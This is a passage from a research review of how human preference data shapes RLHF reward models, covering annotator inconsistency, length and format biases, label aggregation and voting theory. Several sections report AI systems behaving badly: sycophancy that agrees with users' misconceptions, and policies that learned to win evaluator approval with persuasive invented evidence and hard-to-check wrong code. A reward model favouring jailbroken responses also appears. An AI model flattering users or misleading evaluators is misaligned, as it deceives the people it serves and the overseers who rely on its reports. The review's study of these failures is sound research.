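The new model's AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref, a gain of 0.16 over the Bradley–Terry model, and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, a gain of 0.10. Its accuracy in predicting annotators' choices stayed the same, at 66% and 68%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how votes would spread over the five possible scores reached an AUROC of 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy. This is progress, but a model with an AUROC of about 0.6 is still a weak detector of divided pairs. A developer who used it to discard those pairs would also lose many on which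 people agreed.

AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge the researchers tested picked a winner for 74% of pairs that divided annotators and 73% of pairs with high agreement. The researchers also used their five-score model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying response every time.

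### Answers without an opinion behind them

So far we have assumed that annotators have preferences. Survey researchers have doubted a similar assumption about survey respondents since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many citizens lack meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians have long fought over. Many people answered almost at random when asked the same question months apart. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

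Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, disputed this and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the view that grew out of such work, that people have stable attitudes which surveys measure with error. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argued that neither explanation accounts for most of the problem. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave different answers to the same two-option question within a single survey. Better wording made no significant difference. Jenke and King attribute a large part of the inconsistency to randomness in human choice.

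Asking each person the same question twice isn't enough to show why their answers differ. If 23% of people change their answer, it could be that everyone has a clear preference and follows it 87% of the time, or that 54% of people always give the same answer and the other 46% choose at random. Collecting more answers would reveal everyone's preference in the first case, but in the second, nearly half of the people have no preference to reveal. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to ask each person at least three times.

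Psychologists also describe a middle ground, called constructed preferences, which people form while answering, out of whatever seems relevant at the time. A 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact, but people choose differently depending on which one they read. A constructed preference contains some information, but it may not carry over to another wording or another day.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points.

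| Classification | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The chatbot repeats the user's message word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The chatbot agrees that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

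Classifying the greeting as a non-attitude is an interpretation. The researchers used that label largely when they could see no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges received it. A careless click would produce the same ratings. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases studied, but the researchers selected those cases for their inconsistent ratings, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

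It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. At the same similarity threshold, the paper's main text reports a rate of 19.9% among 683 pairs of similar items, while an appendix reports 54.9% among 43,933 pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied rewording, using the harm ratings from PluriHarms. They used embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, to find seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In one of these, both prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

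The prompts in some of these pairs are only loosely equivalent. In one pair, one prompt is about the degrees most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the other is about where its chief executive went to college. In another, only one prompt includes the statement that the user wants to find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", which is a sensible reason to rate that prompt as less harmful. The reactor pair is the most convincing of the three.

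### Whether filtering changes the verdict

The paper's most important claim is that inconsistent annotators are also more permissive. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If this is right, inconsistent annotators bias a safety dataset towards "harmless" verdicts as well as adding random noise.

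However, "inconsistent" means something different here than in the PRISM analysis. Annotators rated each prompt only once, so PluriHarms grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. It then divided this by the variation expected from grouping that person's ratings at random.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to harmful. By this measure, an annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 looks consistent, while one who rates a request for help at 10 and a request for methods at 95 looks inconsistent, though the second may have read more carefully. People who judge by topic might well give higher ratings overall, because they also rate harmless prompts on alarming subjects as harmful. That would produce the same correlation even if every annotator had an opinion.

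Filtering out inconsistent annotators appears to flip the majority verdict for about 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% given as the paper's headline result. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Only the two together come to about 18.6%. Any split of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, and the paper gives no figure for a random half.

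It is also uncertain how well results from these ratings apply to RLHF. A person who rates a response 87 the first time and 54 the second might still prefer it to the alternative both times. Pairwise choices remove this kind of drift, but they can be inconsistent in other ways, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they call the benefit of filtering an open question.

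### Does the noise average out?

The standard reply that inconsistency doesn't matter much with enough data is largely correct for purely random errors. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer response B to response A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2. If 20% of all labels then flip at random, about 73% still favor B. The gap shrinks to about 1, but B still ranks higher.

Wu tested this by swapping labels in Anthropic's early comparison data before training reward models. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the two responses' scores shrank more sharply, halving at 16% swapped labels for the small model and at 33% for a larger one. Smaller gaps give the KL penalty more weight in reinforcement learning.

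When Wu reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, where annotators are most likely to lack a firm view, the signal was nearly destroyed. Doing the same to the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. But annotators with no opinion would choose at random and get about half the labels "right", so the experiment overstates the harm they would do.

Averaging does not remove an error that many annotators share. About 90 annotators rated both reactor prompts, and the average was 80 for one and 65 for the other. If the two requests are equivalent, adding annotators would only make the estimate of the wording's effect more precise.

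A more sophisticated reply is to use a statistical model that, for example, estimates a separate error rate for each annotator or adds effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that they would lump together cases that need different treatment, since a developer should exclude non-attitudes but keep minority tastes. I think the more basic problem is the data. If each annotator judges each pair once, a careless person and a person with unusual taste can disagree with the majority equally often, and a model can't tell them apart without a further assumption. Repeating questions would help, but then the developer has already run the check that the model was supposed to replace.

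Inattention is the simplest explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the strangest ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Their data offer a better argument, since only 5% of annotators rated the two harmless Goldman Sachs questions more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts. People who clicked at random would have been inconsistent on both. Attention could still lapse more often on technical prompts, but a few careless workers cannot explain the difference.

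Basic checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to judge individual annotators. This seems optimistic, because with 20 repeats, a self-consistency rate of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling all 500 repeats across the project would reduce this to about 2 points and could show which kinds of prompt people answer least consistently.

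## Checking what annotators reward besides quality

Annotators who share a bias agree with each other, so the reward model learns the bias from labels that look reliable.

Tests can establish whether a computer program works, so programming tasks can help show what annotators reward besides quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct. They compared the verdicts with the full test suite for each problem, which had 34 tests on average. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the test results. The correlation was higher, at 0.59, with whether the program passed just the two simplest tests. Students in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple inputs, so part of the agreement between students came from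 this shortcut.

Most prompts have no test suite, so researchers pick a feature that should matter little, such as length, and measure how strongly people's choices and the reward model's scores correlate with it.

### Longer responses

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies response length in three datasets. In WebGPT, annotators compared answers to open-ended questions. Preferences in Stack are inferred from upvotes on a technical question site. RLCD contains no human choices, because its creators prompted a language model to write one good and one bad response.

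| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain from RLHF that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT annotators only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the model exaggerated this preference. If people had a faint preference for length and cared about nothing else, a perfect reward model's scores would follow length exactly but differ only slightly. Better evidence comes from training, where the reward models learned length more easily than whatever else the annotators cared about. Their predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most examples, and their confident predictions, including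 the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, almost all of the gain in reward disappeared.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal RLHF. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because when the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers were longer than the policy's and won only 48% of the time.

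An obvious remedy is to balance the data, so the team removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the positive correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, perhaps partly because less data remained. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

### Responses that agree with the user

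Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparison data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from these features alone. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

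All else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Annotators also favoured truthful responses, and these two preferences conflicted whenever the user was wrong.

A second experiment tested this conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive response endorsing the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement itself, because the bare corrections lacked an explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet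 access also judged each pair. They usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers made these cases difficult on purpose. They used another reward model to select each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts. They also defined "hard" misconceptions as those Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have failed partly because it couldn't recognize the misconceptions as false, rather than because it favored agreement.

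Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias passes into a policy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and compare responses that endorse the belief with responses that correct it. Under weak optimisation, the policy becomes more sycophantic if the endorsing responses have the higher average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, this happens exactly when

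$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{endorsing} \succ \text{correcting})}{P(\text{correcting} \succ \text{endorsing})}\right] > 0$$

where the average covers all such pairs. This is not the same as winning most comparisons. Suppose an endorsing response beats nine of ten corrections 60% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, because one crushing defeat outweighs nine narrow wins. Strong optimisation can reverse the direction again, since a few endorsing responses with very high scores may then dominate.

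To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the chosen responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not trace the scores back to annotators, and a reward model that can't identify the right answer could produce the same result.

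Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this. If they are right, a team could reduce the bias by having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses.

Human comparisons are probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of models from five families, covering every available stage of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. This further training begins with imitating example answers, before any comparisons.

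### How to audit a set of comparisons

Suppose a team wants to know whether its annotators favour bulleted lists. It finds 1,000 comparisons in which exactly one response is a list, and annotators chose the list in 620 of them (all numbers here are invented). But these lists tend to be longer than the other responses, so the team sorts the pairs by length and adds the reward model's prediction for each pair.

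| Pairs with one list | Number | Annotators chose the list | Average probability the reward model gives the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List is longer | 700 | 490 (70%) | 78% |
| Similar length | 200 | 104 (52%) | 66% |
| List is shorter | 100 | 26 (26%) | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 72% |

When the two responses were similar in length, annotators chose the one with a list 52% of the time, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Their apparent preference for lists may therefore have come entirely from length. On the same pairs, the reward model gives the response with a list a 66% chance of being chosen, so it has learned to reward lists regardless of length.

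The last column averages the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, because counting how often the reward model scores the list higher would exaggerate the model's bias. If 60% of people prefer the list in every pair, a perfect reward model scores the list higher every time, so the count would give 100% instead of 60%.

Lists may also differ from prose in other ways, such as accuracy or tone, and sorting pairs on all of them would soon leave none to compare. Rewriting the responses avoids this problem. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. It then rewrote them back, so that both versions in a pair had gone through the rewriter. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers also scored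 the pairs with four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Model error doesn't account for all of this disagreement. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of three annotators will still pick the other 35% of the time, so even a perfect model would often be scored as wrong. Annotators could also call a tie, which the paper's formula appears to count as a vote against the exaggerated version.

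These reservations can't easily explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' scores went against the majority preference more than half the time. Across all five features, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated response (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models tended to score it higher (0.36).

The results for agreement with the user show why a team should compare individual pairs as well as overall win rates. The reward models chose the agreeable version only slightly less often than people did, but they contradicted the human majority in about 41% of those pairs. AI judges were much more biased toward the agreeable version overall, choosing it about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

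The training data offered a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, structured responses beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could easily learn to consistently prefer jargon, even though the preference in the data is quite weak.

### Finding biases nobody thought to look for

This kind of audit only tests features that someone chose in advance. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding features in the data. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features, each a recurring way in which the two responses in a pair differ. About four are active in any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words from examples, and a second one checks whether the description fits new pairs. A logistic regression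 then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features were readable, but they achieved only about two-thirds of a normal reward model's improvement over guessing.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
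|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

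The first three rows concern confidence, which researchers already suspected could hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators tended to underestimate factual errors in assertive responses. Movva and colleagues' results suggest that the preference for confidence depends on the setting. HH-RLHF annotators disliked hedging, but in PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects like abortion and religion, people preferred neutrality. A developer who mixes these datasets trains one reward model on contradictory preferences.

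The sustainability result shows that a feature can be misleading without its context. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were right to reject those responses, but a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

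*Inverse Constitutional AI* uses a language model to search for a short list of written principles that would reproduce the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues found that the method missed the preference against refusals on Arena.

A team can't tell from accuracy alone whether its annotators reward something besides quality, because if they favour a superficial feature, a model that relies on it more will predict their choices better. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs for each HH-RLHF response: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. The models became much better at telling chosen from rejected responses, and the best AUROC rose from a baseline below 0.74 to 0.84.

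### When people really do want the list

Long or formatted answers are sometimes better, because a longer answer may contain more information and a list may be easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment supports the objection for lists. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often, even though the rewriting was meant to keep the content the same. The models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature.

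Treating such a preference as an error can make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the five biases by adding comparisons in which the losing response had been rewritten to exaggerate one of them. The rate at which the models contradicted people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. But for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already agreed with people and the training pushed them away from that agreement.

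Even a strong majority preference isn't universal. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

It is less clear what people want when a response agrees with them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found that it did not evaluate how people perceive the responses that researchers call sycophantic. Users may disagree about whether a response is flattery or ordinary politeness.

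A preference can also be genuine but still a bad training target. Arena users often preferred a response that complied with a toxic request to one that correctly refused it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these comparisons before training a reward model. This raised the model's accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without making its other results noticeably worse. The original labels accurately recorded what those users wanted, so a developer who reverses them is overruling the users, and no audit can determine when that is justified.

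### Errors that evaluators miss

Comparing a reward model's judgments with people's can't reveal mistakes that both make. Wen and colleagues studied this by training policies with RLHF on tasks with known answers, then asking people to judge the results. The tasks included programming and questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned more for correct verdicts.

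RLHF barely improved the policies' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
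| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. On the reading task, the trained policies made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

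Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. On the reading task, the reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy was given such a short extract that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

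Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and its reward also rose. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the story therefore explains most of the improvement.

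This greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that evaluators with three minutes approved most of the wrong answers these particular policies wrote. A similar failure could occur wherever a reward model lacks the information to check a claim. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 made this danger familiar.

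They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy. About 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their description, which may have inflated the result, but nobody has shown that the result would disappear with the full descriptions.

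## Turning disagreement into training labels

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three choose A. The developer has to turn these votes into a training label, and each way of doing so depends on a different assumption about the two people who chose B.

| Method | Label for a 3–2 vote | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A won | The votes for B were mistakes or don't matter |
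| Every vote as its own example | A won three times, B won twice | All votes deserve equal weight |
| Soft label | 60% for A | The five votes reflect how opinion splits more widely |
| Mean and spread | 60% for A, with a separate estimate of how much opinions vary | Votes contain enough information to separate quality from disagreement |
| Reliability weights | Depends on who chose A | One response is better, and some annotators are better at spotting it |
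| Dropping the pair | None | Contested pairs are of little use in training |

### Majority votes and soft labels

Developers usually take the majority vote, as *Diverging Preferences* notes. This works well when disagreement is mostly error. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice among three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator.

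Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a majority label is the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of people prefer A, its score should be 0.41 higher than B's, and if 90% do, the gap should be 2.2. A majority label removes the contrary votes that would limit the gap, so training would keep widening it indefinitely in both cases. In practice, the gap stays finite because training is short and the model has to fit other pairs too, but its size no longer reflects how the votes were split.

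A soft label preserves the split. If a share $s$ of annotators chose A, and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -s\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-s)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when $d = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is 0.41 for a 3–2 vote.

Treating each vote as a separate example gives the same best gap, 0.41, because the losses from three votes for A and two for B add up to exactly five times the soft-label loss. The main difference is that a pair with five votes now counts five times as much as a pair with one.

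A third version draws one of the votes at random as the label in each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that this has the same expected loss as soft labels. In the paper's image classification experiments, it worked better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available. It is unclear whether this also holds for comparisons of AI responses.

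A soft label based on only a few votes can be far from the true share of people who prefer a response. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating this share to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 votes per pair when the true share is between 30% and 70%, depending on how confident the developer wants to be. With five votes and a true share of 60%, the majority will choose the less popular response 32% of the time. All five voters will agree about 9% of the time, which makes the soft label 0% or 100%, so training pushes up the gap between the two responses' rewards without limit. These errors partly cancel out over many similar pairs.

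*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues on principle that a model that outputs probabilities should learn from soft labels, which record the distribution of votes, rather than from only the most common vote. In practice, the advantage is modest. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on a benchmark of real human preferences. The table shows accuracy for two of the training datasets. Its last two rows are for models that also predict a spread.

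| Training method | RewardBench (MultiPref) | RewardBench (HelpSteer3) | Human preferences (MultiPref) | Human preferences (HelpSteer3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.9% | 77.7% | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| Soft label | 71.7% | 79.4% | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 78.7% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Reward models trained on soft labels were slightly better at predicting human preferences, but on RewardBench the result depended on the dataset. The benefit was clearer in the predicted probabilities, which were least accurate on human preferences when the model was trained on majority votes.

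### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

With soft labels, a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the alternative that *Diverging Preferences* later extended, in which the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. In their simpler version, the chance that someone prefers A is

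$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine these means and standard deviations, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number never changes a predicted vote. If 60% of people prefer A, for example, the votes fit a difference in means of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1 just as well as a difference of 3.6 with both at 10. When the team trained such a model on comparisons alone, the predicted means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, so the standard deviation was a poor separate measure of disagreement.

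They solve this by adding two labels, called anchors, for individual responses. One records whether a response's quality is above a low threshold, and the other records whether it is above a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench considerably (last row of the table). However, the anchor labels in that row came from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of disagreement. The much smaller change on human preferences is consistent with this.

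A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that half of people love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a probability for every possible rating, which allows a peak at each end. The method did well on reward-model benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether its peaks match real groups of people.

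### Giving some annotators more weight

Huang and colleagues jointly estimate how reliable each annotator is and which response is better. Their method starts with provisional labels, measures how often each annotator matches them, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, B now has an 80% chance of being better, even though most annotators chose A.

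The method then weights each pair according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Under the paper's formula, the weight is never below one half, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly divided one. The weight changes only how strongly the pair influences training. The label still treats one response as the certain winner, so the best gap between the two responses' scores is still infinite.

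A bigger concern is that the method measures people's reliability by how often they agree with an inferred "true" preference. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and say they don't mean to impose a single correct answer. But if someone's tastes differ from the inferred answer in 80% of pairs, the method will estimate that person's accuracy at 20% and count their vote for B as evidence for A.

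*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* instead suggests weighting annotators by how consistent they are with themselves. This protects people with unusual but stable tastes, though it also gives full weight to someone who always picks the longer response. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison separately, which works only if most labels are right.

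### Votes leave out how much people care

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But A wins the vote 60 to 40, so a model trained on soft labels scores A higher by 0.41, and a majority label favours A even more. Predicting a spread of scores doesn't help, because the formula still requires A to have the higher mean.

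Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score this information low, even though a minority of users need it.

The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons, even with unlimited votes. In the example above, if B were worth only 0.1 to the 40%, A would have the higher average value, but the votes would be the same. The ranking does follow average value when people differ only through random variation that affects every response in the same way. Ordinary mistakes are therefore much less harmful here than differences in what people need.

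### Reward models as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from the pooled comparisons of people who disagree. If annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and the model can give each response any score, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means a response's average chance of beating another response.

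With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority winner. With three, the results can be surprising. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats every other option head to head, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of people will choose B, but 60% chose A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count that RLHF inherits.

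Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of people rank A last, so the Borda count captures some information about how strong people's preferences are that a vote between A and B would miss. But it does so only because C is in the data. A reward model's ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses annotators saw.

Annotators could also exploit this rule. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

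The theorem describes an idealised case, since annotators usually see only a few responses to each prompt and the reward model has to generalise from other prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can generate a vast range of responses and the data change as the policy learns.

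Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the practical consequences on the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on both isn't given the criterion used in each comparison. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one that complied with the jailbreak.

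| Reward model | Comparisons used | Scored the jailbroken response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts a distribution, uses its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts a distribution, uses its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, and the jailbreak rate rose. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. A simpler model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation lowered the jailbreak rate less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these scores, so the table shows only which responses the reward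 models would favour.

For this dataset, a developer could simply train two reward models, since the purpose of each comparison is known. The method is more useful when annotators have interpreted the same instructions differently and nobody has recorded how.

### Asking people how much they care

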